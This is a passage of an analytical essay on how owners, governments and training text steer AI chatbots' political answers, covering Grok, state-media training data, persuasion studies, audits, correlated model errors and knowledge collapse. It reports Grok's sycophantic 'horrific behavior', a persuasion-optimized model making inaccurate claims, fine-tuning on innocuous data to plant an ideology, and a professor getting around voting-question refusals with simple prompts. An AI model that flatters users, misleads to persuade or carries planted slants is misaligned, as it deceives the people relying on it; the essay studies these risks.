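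xAI paused Grok's replies that evening and later apologized. Its explanation, in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, was that an update on July 7 had accidentally brought back old instructions, which stayed live for 16 hours. Musk said that Grok had been too eager to please its users. Outsiders can't tell how much the accident, the users and the weekend's new instructions each contributed. On July 11 xAI told Grok not to trust the mainstream media blindly, and on July 15 it restored an earlier version that allowed politically incorrect answers.

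The New York Times measured the effect of these changes by asking Grok 41 political questions under instructions from different dates. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* reports that Grok declined under the May instructions to say whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, but answered under the July 6 instructions that the left had been. By July 11 more than half of the answers had moved to the right, mostly on government and the economy, and about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues, according to the passage quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). A version for businesses, which ran without these instructions, gave fairly neutral answers like those of ChatGPT and Gemini. So the instructions probably caused most of the shift, but they did not move every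 answer in the direction Musk wanted.

### How far an owner can move a model

The Argument attributes the limits of Musk's efforts to the training text. It argues that English books and newspapers mostly express liberal values, so later training only adds a layer to a liberal model. Several results fit this view. *AI's Political Architecture* reports that participants in the largest study of how Americans perceive bias in AI models rated Grok the most left-wing of the major models released by late summer 2025. In June 2026 The Washington Post tested six chatbots, including Arya, which the right-wing platform Gab advertises as built on "conservative principles". Arya gave only left-leaning arguments twelve times as often as it gave only right-leaning ones. Grok 4.3 gave only left-leaning arguments in 40 percent of its answers, more often than it gave only right-leaning ones, according to The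 Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*.

But on transgender rights Grok gave only right-leaning arguments, which matched Musk's public position. *PoliticsBench* (2026) scored eight models from −100 (most conservative) to +100 (most liberal). Seven scored between 19 and 39, and Grok averaged about −8, though its scores varied so much that the average was not statistically different from zero. In the tests before Sweden's election, *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* found that Grok's positions were the least like those of the other five models, with more support, for example, for deporting people for minor offenses and for life sentences for teenagers.

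The most direct evidence against The Argument's view comes from an experiment by Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026). In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, they gave GPT-4.1 additional training on 200 economics questions with right-leaning answers. The answers were dry and factually defensible, mentioned no parties or politicians, and passed OpenAI's checks. The model's answers then moved to the right on subjects the additional training had not covered, such as criminal justice and the environment. Training on left-leaning answers to the same questions moved the model to the left. Its score on a standard mathematics test stayed within a percentage point of the original, so the training had not simply damaged it.

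This method is powerful but imprecise. The researchers also scored how extreme the models' answers were, from 0 to 1, on questions that invited far-right views and questions that invited far-left ones. The original model scored 0.09 on the far-right questions and 0.11 on the far-left ones. The right-leaning economics training raised both scores, to 0.28 and 0.31. A model trained on 100 conversations that favored country music scored 0.65 on the far-right questions. An owner who wants a mildly conservative chatbot could therefore end up with one too extreme for most customers.

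Training text seems to determine a model's politics on subjects where nobody has intervened, which is most of them. An owner can still change the answers on a few chosen subjects, or shift the whole model if the owner accepts the side effects. *The Neutral Mask*, a 2026 study of Meta's Llama 3.1, suggests one reason such changes are possible. It argues that post-training makes a model's answers look neutral but leaves partisan patterns intact inside the model.

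### Choosing the sources, or writing them

In October 2026 the research studio Convovo asked Grok 4.7 and GPT-6.1 Sol three times each whom to vote for in 479 American races, telling them to name one candidate. Grok chose Republicans 92 percent of the time (IBTimes UK, *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races*, 2026), and GPT chose Democrats 97 percent of the time. Those percentages leave out refusals, which were common. Based on the full counts in the Taiwanese news report *AI也有政黨傾向？* (林, 2026), Grok recommended a Republican in 66 percent of its 1,437 answers, and GPT recommended a Democrat in 75 percent of the same number.

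Much of Grok's result seems to have come from its web searches. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) reports that the searches returned a Christian conservative voter guide for 39 percent of answers and the site of Turning Point Action, a conservative campaign group, for 23 percent. When Convovo turned off search and listed the candidates, Grok refused all three times in 441 of the 479 races, and GPT did so in 43. Listing the candidates may also have affected the refusals. Since Grok writes its own search queries, its training may have influenced which pages it found.

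An owner can also write the sources. Musk launched Grokipedia in October 2025 with about 885,000 articles. *What did Elon change?* (2025) found that 56 percent of the articles it collected were adapted from Wikipedia, and that these were on average about 90 percent similar to the Wikipedia versions. The biographies of politicians differ more. *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (Koch and Posztos, 2026) used a language classifier to estimate whether each sentence's writer supported conservatives or liberals. In February 2026, 89 percent of Republicans' biographies read as more conservative on Grokipedia than on Wikipedia, compared with 53 percent of Democrats'.

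The reason may be that Grok writes about each politician in the voice of their supporters. It does not seem to be favoritism toward Republicans. Koch and Posztos compared 1,022 biographies with the politicians' voting records in Congress. On both sites, the more conservative the politician, the more conservative the author seemed, but this effect was about twice as strong on Grokipedia. The most liberal politicians' biographies were therefore further left on Grokipedia than on the other site. Grokipedia gave no measurable extra help to Republicans whose races Musk's political committee had funded.

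The comparison is sound but limited, because the classifier cannot distinguish text that takes a side from text that describes one. It gave a Wikipedia sentence about Ohio's governor signing an abortion law almost no chance of having a conservative author. Grokipedia's version begins by calling him "a longstanding pro-life advocate", and the classifier rated it almost certain to have a conservative author. Many readers would consider that phrase a fair description of the governor.

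Grokipedia can influence people who never visit it, since other AI systems had cited it about 356,000 times by March 2026. It could also become training text for other models.

### Rules in China and the United States

China requires companies to get approval before offering a chatbot to the public, as governments once did for books. Rules in force since August 2023 require AI-generated content to uphold "core socialist values", and companies must register their models and pass a security assessment. Technical guidance from February 2024 covers several of the five points of control. Under this guidance, developers should not use a source of training text if more than 5 percent of a sample is illegal or harmful, a category that includes political content. The finished model should refuse at least 95 percent of the test questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5 percent of those it ought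 to answer. The limit on refusals stops a company from complying by making its chatbot refuse all political questions.

*Political censorship in large language models originating from China* compared Chinese and foreign models on questions about Chinese politics. The Chinese models refused more often, and their answers were shorter and less accurate. Government rules are a likely cause, but these models also learned from text that Chinese censors had already filtered. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* notes that the effects of language, training text and local law are hard to separate. Refusals are easier to notice than the kind of answer described in *DeepSeek for healthcare*. Asked about the Chinese government's past failures in public health, DeepSeek replied that it was important to focus on "positive achievements".

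The United States government has mostly steered models through its power as a customer. In July 2025 President Trump signed the order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It requires agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral, and its main example of a forbidden ideology is diversity, equity and inclusion. In December the White House budget office told agencies to write these principles into their contracts. Vendors must supply documents about how their models work and give officials a way to report bad answers, but they don't have to hand over the models' trained parameters.

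The order does not apply to what companies sell to the public, and a developer could satisfy it with a separate version for the government. Eleven months after the order, The Washington Post still found that GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80 percent of its answers. The order could matter more if companies decided a single version was cheaper, or feared losing other government business. It also leaves officials to judge what counts as neutral, so the standard could change with the next administration.

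### State media in the training text

A government can also influence models it does not regulate, by filling the web with text that developers later collect. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) conducted the main study of this, *State media control influences large language models*, in six parts. They began with about 730,000 Chinese news articles that the state had either scripted or chosen for a Communist Party study app, then searched for long stretches of the same wording in the Chinese portion of CulturaX, an open collection of training text.

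About 3.1 million documents matched, which is 1.64 percent of the total and 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share that matched ranged from about 3 to 24 percent. Because other sites had copied the text, only 12 percent of the matches came from known government or news sites, and a developer who blocked those sites would still keep the other 88 percent.

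To test whether such text changes a model's answers, the researchers gave Llama 2, an open-weight model, extra training on scripted articles. After 6,400 articles, its answers in Chinese were more favorable to China's government than the original model's almost 80 percent of the time. Other state-controlled news on the same subjects had a weaker effect, and ordinary Chinese web text had the weakest. This suggests that the scripting mattered, not just the language or topic.

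Nobody outside the companies knows exactly what commercial models were trained on, so the evidence about them is indirect. The researchers gave five of them the first half of distinctive phrases from the state's articles, and the models completed between 3 and 10 percent of the phrases, at least as high a share as for common web phrases. The team also asked GPT-3.5 the same political questions in Chinese and English, then translated the answers so that nine research assistants could compare them without knowing which was which. The assistants judged the Chinese answer more favorable to China's government 75.3 percent of the time. For questions that were not about China, they chose the Chinese answer about half the time, as expected by chance.

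The researchers also compared 37 countries, each home to at least 70 percent of its language's speakers. Where the press was less free, models gave more favorable answers about the government in the local language than in English. They later repeated the test on current models and found a correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and favorable answers. This correlation could have other causes, such as a general reluctance to criticize rulers in writing, but the training experiment shows that the proposed cause can produce the effect, so the overall case is fairly strong.

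Speakers of smaller languages are probably the most exposed to state media. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), which collected 118 million state-media articles, found that such articles make up as much as 17.8 percent of web text in Uyghur. Developers can remove some of this material. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model for European languages whose developers filtered Russian text by topic as well as by site. They reasoned that Russian law had silenced one side on subjects such as gay rights, so even honest websites would give a lopsided picture. But this filtering also means that developers decide which Russian opinions the model learns from.

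### How much a chatbot can persuade

Steering a model matters only if its answers affect people. In the largest test, published in Science in December 2025, Kobi Hackenburg and his colleagues had 76,977 British adults discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models. The researchers instructed the models to argue for a particular position. The most persuasive setup moved people by about 16 points on a 100-point scale, and by 26 points if they had disagreed at the start. A month later, between 36 and 42 percent of a conversation's effect remained.

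Post-training a model for persuasion made it up to 51 percent more persuasive, and changing its instructions made it up to 27 percent more persuasive. The model's size and the use of personal information about the participant mattered less. Filling the conversation with factual claims worked best, but about 30 percent of the claims from the most persuasive setup were inaccurate, compared with 16 percent across the whole study. An owner who rewarded a model only for changing people's minds could make it less truthful without intending to.

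A study in Nature the same month tested chatbots on 2,306 American, 1,530 Canadian and 2,118 Polish voters before real elections. In the United States, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved Trump's supporters 3.9 points toward her on a 100-point scale, and one arguing for Trump moved her supporters 1.5 points toward him. The effects in Canada and Poland were about 10 points. In all three countries, the chatbots that argued for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims.

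Less obvious steering can work too. Belshaw's *So apparently I should be using ChatGPT* reproduces an account of an experiment by Jillian Fisher and others. In the experiment, Democrats who talked to a model with a Republican slant became more likely to take Republican positions, and the reverse held for Republicans. The effect was stronger when nobody had warned them about the slant.

None of these experiments can show which way ordinary use will move opinion, because the researchers chose the direction. They told one chatbot to support Harris and another to support Trump, and both had some success. Outside a study, few people have such conversations. *Грок обирає республіканців, а OpenAI обирає демократів* (Сизов, 2026) cites an October 2026 Pew survey in which only 8 percent of Americans said they used chatbots for election information. If a chatbot moved all of these users by 3.9 points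 in the same direction, average opinion would move by about 0.3 points. It would move less if rival chatbots had opposite slants.

With their default settings, ChatGPT's and Grok's consumer apps refused to answer Convovo's question about whom to vote for, although Tapan Parikh, the Cornell professor who led the study, got around the refusals with simple prompts. The experiments are better evidence of what a company could do if it deliberately changed those settings.

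### Published rules and outside audits

Some developers publish rules for how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution. Critics can hold a company to its published rules, but its models may not follow them. The rules also cover only part of the process that shapes a model's answers. Timoneda notes that an outsider who sees a changed answer usually can't tell whether post-training, an instruction or a filter changed it.

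xAI's published instructions have the same weakness. In July 2025 users found that Grok 4 sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering questions about abortion or immigration. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* explains that the published instructions did not tell it to. Grok probably did this because it had learned that Musk owned xAI. In 2026 Convovo noticed extra hidden instructions in some of its requests to Grok, according to Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026).

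Auditors avoid this problem by testing the answers themselves, but their results depend heavily on how the questions are written. *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026) found that Grok was less willing to go along with a pro-Russian stance when the questions came from filled-in templates than when another model wrote them. In their own tests, OpenAI writes about 500 questions with five different slants, and Anthropic asks for opposing positions on paired questions. Both companies examine only one answer at a time, so they would miss a model that gives in after a user has argued with it for several turns.

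The product an auditor tests also matters. Convovo's main results came from the interface for software developers, and OpenAI objected that they did not reflect what people see in ChatGPT. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) instead tested the default consumer models of six developers, with 15 ordinary questions about voting and five about disputed claims in each state. Those models are closer to what voters see, but a company can change a consumer model the day after the test.

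Audits also need a standard of neutrality, and they use different ones. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) describes a study in which more than 10,000 Americans judged the slant of answers from 24 models. The Washington Post instead counted how often a model gave only one side's arguments. By that measure, Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most balanced of the six chatbots, giving both sides in 93 percent of its answers. When the newspaper asked whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territory, Gemini was the only one to offer an argument in favor.

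## What would tip the outcome

An outside audit can show that a company has changed its chatbot's answers, but how much the change matters depends on what else people can consult. If users can easily reach a competing chatbot that gives a different answer, a slant affects one company's customers instead of a whole country. Whether AI centralizes epistemic authority depends largely on how many companies supply good models, how similar the models' answers are, how easily people can switch or alter models, and whether people keep producing knowledge that does not come from a model.

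### How many companies supply the answers

Training a leading model is a fixed cost, as reporting and typesetting are for a newspaper. Stanford's AI Index for 2024 estimated that the computing used to train GPT-4 cost $78 million and that used to train Google's Gemini Ultra cost $191 million. Both models date from 2023, and leading developers have spent more since. The company with the most users pays the least per user for training, but its advantage is smaller than a radio network's was because every extra answer takes some computing.

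Similarweb, a company that estimates web traffic, put ChatGPT's share of visits to chatbot sites at about 87 percent in January 2025 and about 65 percent a year later. Google's Gemini rose from about 6 to about 21 percent. By the share-based measure, the effective number of chatbots rose from about 1.3 to 2.1. ChatGPT's weekly users have kept growing, from the roughly 900 million that The Argument reported in early 2026 to more than 1.2 billion.

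These shares leave out the AI answers people get by default. Google puts AI answers above its search results, and in January 2026 Apple announced that Google's Gemini models would help run a new version of Siri, its phone assistant. Someone who has never chosen a chatbot may therefore get most of her AI answers from Google's models, whichever phone she owns.

Open-weight models make it cheaper to enter the market, since a newcomer can build a service on one without paying to train it. The best of them come from Chinese developers and are some months behind the leading closed models. That lag matters a lot to a software company but less to someone asking about a tax rule, which last year's models could usually explain. According to The Argument, older models now run on a single workstation.

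A new American rule could widen the lag. Since November 19, 2026, it has required licenses for advanced AI chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies (*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, from the law firm Morrison Foerster, 2026). Chinese developers had been using Nvidia chips in overseas data centers without importing them. Moonshot, which makes the open-weight Kimi models, expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely, according to unnamed sources cited in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026).

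Suppose each release starts four months behind the best closed model and falls further behind until the next one. The lag then averages seven months if releases come every six months, and ten if they come every twelve. The effect would be larger if the lost computing power also made each release weaker. Developers elsewhere could fill the gap, and nobody can withdraw a model that people have already downloaded. Chinese models are also subject to their government's content rules, so having more of them adds less variety on some subjects than on others.

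If the effective number of suppliers, counting search engines and phones, fell back toward 1, that would point to centralization. So would open-weight models falling so far behind that people noticed the difference on ordinary factual questions.

### When five sources count as one

Having several suppliers of information does little to protect people from error if the suppliers all make the same mistakes. Suppose five chatbots estimate how many people attended a march. If their errors are unrelated, some guess too high and others too low, so the average is better than a typical guess. But averaging doesn't help if all five rely on the same exaggerated police report.

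To put a number on this, let each of n sources have errors with variance v, which is the average squared error when the errors average out to zero. Let r be the correlation between the errors of any two sources, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The average of all n sources then has variance

[nv + n(n − 1)rv] / n² = v × [1 + (n − 1)r] / n

The term nv comes from each source's own errors, and the other term comes from the n(n − 1) ways of pairing one source with another. The average of m independent sources would have variance v/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent sources that would be just as reliable:

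m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

*Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives the same derivation for votes. Survey statisticians have long used the formula because neighbors tend to give similar answers, so a pollster learns less from interviewing ten people on one street than ten people on ten streets. For equally used sources, the formula also matches the share-based measure, with r in place of the similarity score. But r counts only shared errors, so two sources are not penalized for agreeing when both are right.

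For example, five sources with r = 0.8 count as 5/4.2, or about 1.2, independent sources. With r = 0.2, they count as 5/1.8, or about 2.8. Fifty sources with r = 0.8 still count as only 50/40.2, or about 1.2, because the result can never exceed 1/r, however many sources there are.

Researchers have measured r for groups of real models, mostly because developers use panels of models to grade other models' work. The table combines results from *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026), Kohli's *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) and *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), in that order.

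| Task | Models | Average r | Effective number | Most that any number of models could reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting software that uses cryptography | 5 | 0.52 | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| Choosing the better of two AI answers | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 | 4.9 |

The choice of models matters as well as the task. On the test in the last row, Kohli found that a different panel of nine models counted as only 2.0.

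In the sentence test, Kohli gave nine models from seven developers 1,000 pairs of sentences, each of which 100 people had already judged. All nine models were wrong on the same 51 pairs, whereas fewer than one such pair would be expected if their errors were independent. The majority vote was right 72.0 percent of the time, compared with 71.8 percent for the best single model. A majority vote of nine models with the same accuracy but independent errors would have been right about 94 percent of the time. Even when all nine models agreed, they were right only 91 percent of the time.

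By the same measure, human judges scored 5.8. But the test made their score look better than it should, because it defined the right answer as whatever most of the 100 people chose, so they could never all be wrong together. About half of the mistakes that all nine models shared involved finding a contradiction where most people found none. The models may apply a stricter standard for contradiction, which is less worrying than sharing a false belief about the world.

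*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested models on multiple-choice questions with factual answers. In a set of 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had guessed at random. For 349 models on another set of questions, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when different companies had built them.

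As models improve, their mistakes could become rarer but harder to catch by comparing models. Suppose two models each get 300 of 1,000 questions wrong and give the same wrong answer to 150 of them. A user who compares their answers will see them disagree on half of each model's errors. If each model improves to 50 errors but they share 40, the user will encounter far fewer errors but see the models disagree on only a fifth of them.

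Consulting several models can be less accurate than relying on the best one. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4 percent of questions, but a user who trusted the majority would often have missed it.

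Shared errors also affect who gets past a gatekeeper. Kim and colleagues simulated employers who each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers each ranked applicants at random, 0.3 percent of applicants (0.75 to the twentieth power) would get no interview anywhere. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 percent got none. An author with an unusual manuscript could similarly be rejected everywhere if every publisher used a model to screen submissions.

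The evidence is weaker for open-ended writing. A 2025 study found that different models gave very similar answers to requests such as writing a metaphor about time, and called this an "Artificial Hivemind." In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that the study compared these answers with answers to unrelated requests. Two people writing about time will also produce more similar texts than two people writing about different subjects. Some extra similarity remained under a stricter comparison, and they leave open whether the hivemind is real.

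Models can also leave out the same things. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) connects this to agenda-setting, people's tendency to treat whatever they hear about most as important. If five chatbots answered questions about a city's schools accurately but never mentioned its water supply, the water supply could stay out of local politics.

For epistemic authority, the most useful figure would be r for the most-used chatbots on disputed questions about news, health and policy. At r = 0.4, five equally used chatbots count as 1.9 sources. If r fell to 0.2 and stayed there, they would count as 2.8 sources. If it rose to 0.8, they would count as little more than one.

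### Switching and altering models

An owner can slant a chatbot without losing influence only if most users stay. ChatGPT's falling share of visits shows that people have alternatives, but it doesn't show how many have switched, because new users may have started with Gemini.

Switching chatbots usually takes a few minutes, but several things can discourage people from doing it. A chatbot that remembers a user's job, health and earlier questions may be more helpful than a new one, even if that memory also makes it more likely to agree with her. ChatGPT users can download their old conversations, but another service may not make good use of them. People who rely on whatever their phone or search engine provides won't look for something else until they notice a problem.

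Established companies also learn from their users in ways that newcomers can't. *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?* (2023) points out that people now ask private chatbots questions they once asked on public websites. The leading developers can use those questions, and users' feedback on the answers, to improve their models, while a new competitor has less public text to learn from.

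Users can change a model's answers without switching to another model. Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the prompt reliably produced more varied responses, so someone who wants the strongest minority view can often get it by asking, but few people will ask for a view they don't know exists. Open-weight models allow deeper changes. Since a few hundred training examples can shift a model's politics, a university or church could adapt one for its members. But an altered copy probably keeps most of the original's mistakes. In one of Kim and colleagues' comparisons, two related models from Meta chose the same wrong answer in 97 percent of the cases where both were wrong.

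The most informative test would be whether users leave after an owner visibly changes a chatbot's answers, as xAI did with Grok in July 2025. If a large share moved to other services within a few months, competition would be limiting what owners can do. If hardly anyone left, owners would have more power than the number of rival services suggests.

### Whether people keep producing knowledge

Even many different models would provide little new information if nobody supplied them with new facts. The political scientist Andrew Peterson calls one version of this danger "knowledge collapse", a gradual narrowing of the available information.

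In Peterson's model, 25 people repeatedly choose whether to learn something slowly (in an archive, for example), learn it more easily from AI, or not learn it at all. The model represents the truth as a bell-shaped distribution of possible observations. The archive gives a random observation from the whole distribution, while AI gives one only from within 0.75 standard deviations of the average, which leaves out roughly 40 percent of the possibilities. The latest 100 observations form the public's picture of the truth, and people earn more when they bring that picture closer to the true distribution. Neglected facts therefore become more valuable, which encourages people who notice this to go back to the archive.

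New generations can undo that correction. In the main version, a new generation arrives every ten rounds and takes current public knowledge as the full range of what there is to know. AI then offers only the middle of that narrower range. On a scale from 0 (public knowledge matches the truth) to 1 (the two have nothing in common), the gap after nine generations was 0.09 when AI had no price advantage, 0.22 when it was 20 percent cheaper, and 0.40 when it cost half as much.

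The model has no sharp tipping point, and its results depend heavily on how much AI leaves out. When AI covered everything within two standard deviations, it did hardly any harm. Without new generations, knowledge narrowed only to the limits of what AI covered and then stayed there. A cutoff of 0.75 standard deviations seems severe for well-documented subjects, since a chatbot can describe a minority view to anyone who asks, but it may be reasonable for facts that almost nobody has written down.

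*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) finds a tipping point. It assumes a good decision needs both general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and knowledge of the particular case, such as one patient's symptoms. A doctor who studies a case learns some of both. She benefits from understanding her patient, but most of the benefit from her general discoveries goes to other doctors. If AI tells her what to do for this patient, she has less reason to study, and other doctors lose what she would have discovered.

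The stock of general knowledge, X, changes from one period to the next as follows:

new X = 1 / [Σ² + 1/(X + λIe)]

Here e is each person's effort, I is the number of people who share what they learn, λ is how much general knowledge a unit of effort adds, and Σ² measures how fast the world changes and makes old knowledge obsolete. With the invented values Σ² = 0.1, X = 5 and λIe = 5, the new X is 1/(0.1 + 0.1), or 5, so learning exactly replaces what becomes obsolete. If AI halves people's effort, X falls to 4.3 in the next period and eventually to 3.9. In the full model it falls further, because people with less general knowledge get less out of studying their own cases and so reduce their effort again.

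The outcome depends on how much less effort people put into learning when the reward for it falls. If a 1 percent fall in the reward reduces effort by less than 4 percent, general knowledge settles at a lower level. If it reduces effort by more than 4 percent, a community that starts with too little general knowledge eventually loses all of it. More accurate AI raises the starting amount needed to avoid this. Beyond a certain accuracy, every community where effort falls this sharply loses its general knowledge, however much it had at first.

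In both cases, people's welfare typically rises and then falls as AI becomes more accurate. Sharing knowledge more widely always helps, but with diminishing returns. In very large communities, squaring the number of people who share knowledge only about doubles the AI accuracy that the community can withstand.

*The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) objects that nobody has measured how strongly effort responds, although the main result depends on it. It also disputes the assumption that AI cannot produce general knowledge. Acemoglu and colleagues relax that assumption in an extension of the model, and some general knowledge then survives even if people stop learning. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, criticizes the model because each generation fully replaces the last, so older people are never around to teach the young. The mechanism is plausible, but we can't use the model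 to estimate how close any real community is to collapse.

Good evidence supports the first step, that people contribute less in public once they can ask a chatbot in private. Activity on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions, fell by about 25 percent in the six months after ChatGPT's release. This estimate comes from comparing the site with Russian and Chinese forums, whose users could not easily reach ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, where early versions were less useful. Acemoglu and colleagues cite a similar pattern on Wikipedia, where people read and wrote less on subjects that ChatGPT handled well.

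Fewer posts do not necessarily mean less knowledge. If a chatbot answers a question that Stack Overflow had already answered fifty times, the public loses little. The loss is greater when a programmer solves a new problem in a private conversation and nobody else sees the solution.

AI can also reduce the number of independent sources while the number of articles grows. *RAG Collapse* (2026) gives the example of a writer who asks ChatGPT for the best films of all time and then writes an article about them in her own words. Another chatbot may later find the article and cite it as support for the same list. Software that detects AI-written text would not catch this, because a person wrote the article.

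On the other side, AI now adds general knowledge of its own. It has helped scientists design new proteins and has solved famous open problems in mathematics with proofs that a computer can check. Anyone can rely on such a proof without trusting the company whose model found it, which is unusual for a claim that very few people could check themselves.

Much public knowledge can't be checked by a computer the way a proof can. If nobody reports on an unrecorded meeting, a computer can't establish what the mayor promised there. AI may take away reporters' readers, but it may also make reporters more productive, since it could transcribe thousands of recorded meetings and find stories that newspapers miss. The useful measurements are how many people are paid to gather new facts, how many new problems they solve in public, and how many published claims trace back to a document, an experiment or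 a witness. A long decline in all of these would be much more serious than a fall in website visits.

### How quickly institutions change

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly but think that people and organizations will set the pace of its effects on society. Their example is medicine, where AI may speed up drug discovery but clinical trials still take years. They want to know how drug testing itself could become faster, and don't conclude that hospitals and regulators should stay as they are. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor had similarly compared AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed societies without acting as independent agents.

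Kapoor and colleagues also see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones. When they had AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers. If the gap lasts, AI may become an authority on theorems and software well before it becomes one on history or foreign policy, where no quick test can settle an argument.

Their view fits professional authority better than private belief. A court can refuse to accept a chatbot's reading of a statute, and a medical board can require a doctor's signature. But nobody has to approve what a person believes about a vaccine after asking a chatbot at home. Institutions may therefore be slow to treat AI as an authority even where the people who work in them already do.

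They also argue for resilience, meaning a society's ability to withstand and recover from failures, and they consider it the most neglected defense against AI's risks. For public knowledge, that could mean keeping libraries, independent laboratories and archives of original documents, so that people can find and correct errors that every leading model shares.

### Comparing the remedies

In the model of knowledge collapse, the most direct remedy is to make AI advice less accurate. The Stone Center's *AI and Collective Knowledge* (2026), a summary from the MIT center that published the model, describes a temporary moratorium on AI agents that give advice, followed by a permanent cap on their accuracy. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* considers this politically infeasible. A government would have to let some patients get worse advice today so that doctors would keep learning and later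 patients would benefit. Officials would also have to guess where to set the cap, since nobody knows how strongly the accuracy of AI advice affects people's effort to learn.

Interoperability rules would be much less drastic. A government could require companies to let users move their conversations and stored preferences to a competitor, and require phone makers to offer a choice of assistants. Users could then more easily punish an owner for slanted answers by switching. The rules would do little about errors that assistants share, since a user could switch and get the same wrong answer.

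Competition law can limit control over the default interface. In September 2025 a federal judge barred Google from making exclusive deals to distribute its search engine or its Gemini app, and ordered it to share some search data with competitors. But he let Google keep paying other companies for favorable placement. More competitors don't guarantee more independent answers. The Associated Press ruling of 1945, for example, let more newspapers print the same reports. With r at 0.4, going from five equally used chatbots to ten raises the effective number of sources only from 1.9 to 2.2, much less than halving r would.

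Public models could help lower r if their developers chose different text and training methods. In September 2025 two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing center released Apertus, an open-weight model with documented training data. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, by Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, gives a reason to keep such alternatives. In the paper's theoretical model, replacing several specialized AI systems with one global system makes people's long-run beliefs less accurate on at least one subject. But a public model trained on the usual web text may make many of the same errors as private ones. A government that controls its funding could also pressure its developers over its output, as British ministers did with the BBC.

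Supporting original reporting would increase the supply of facts rather than change the models. It would also pay people for some of the public benefit that Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar say they have too little incentive to provide. In Canada, a 2023 law pushed large platforms to pay for news. Google agreed to contribute 100 million Canadian dollars a year, but Meta blocked news on Facebook and Instagram there instead. Canada also gives qualifying news organizations a tax credit for part of what they pay their journalists. A credit tied to salaries gives officials less room to reward friendly coverage than individual grants would, although someone still has to decide which organizations qualify.
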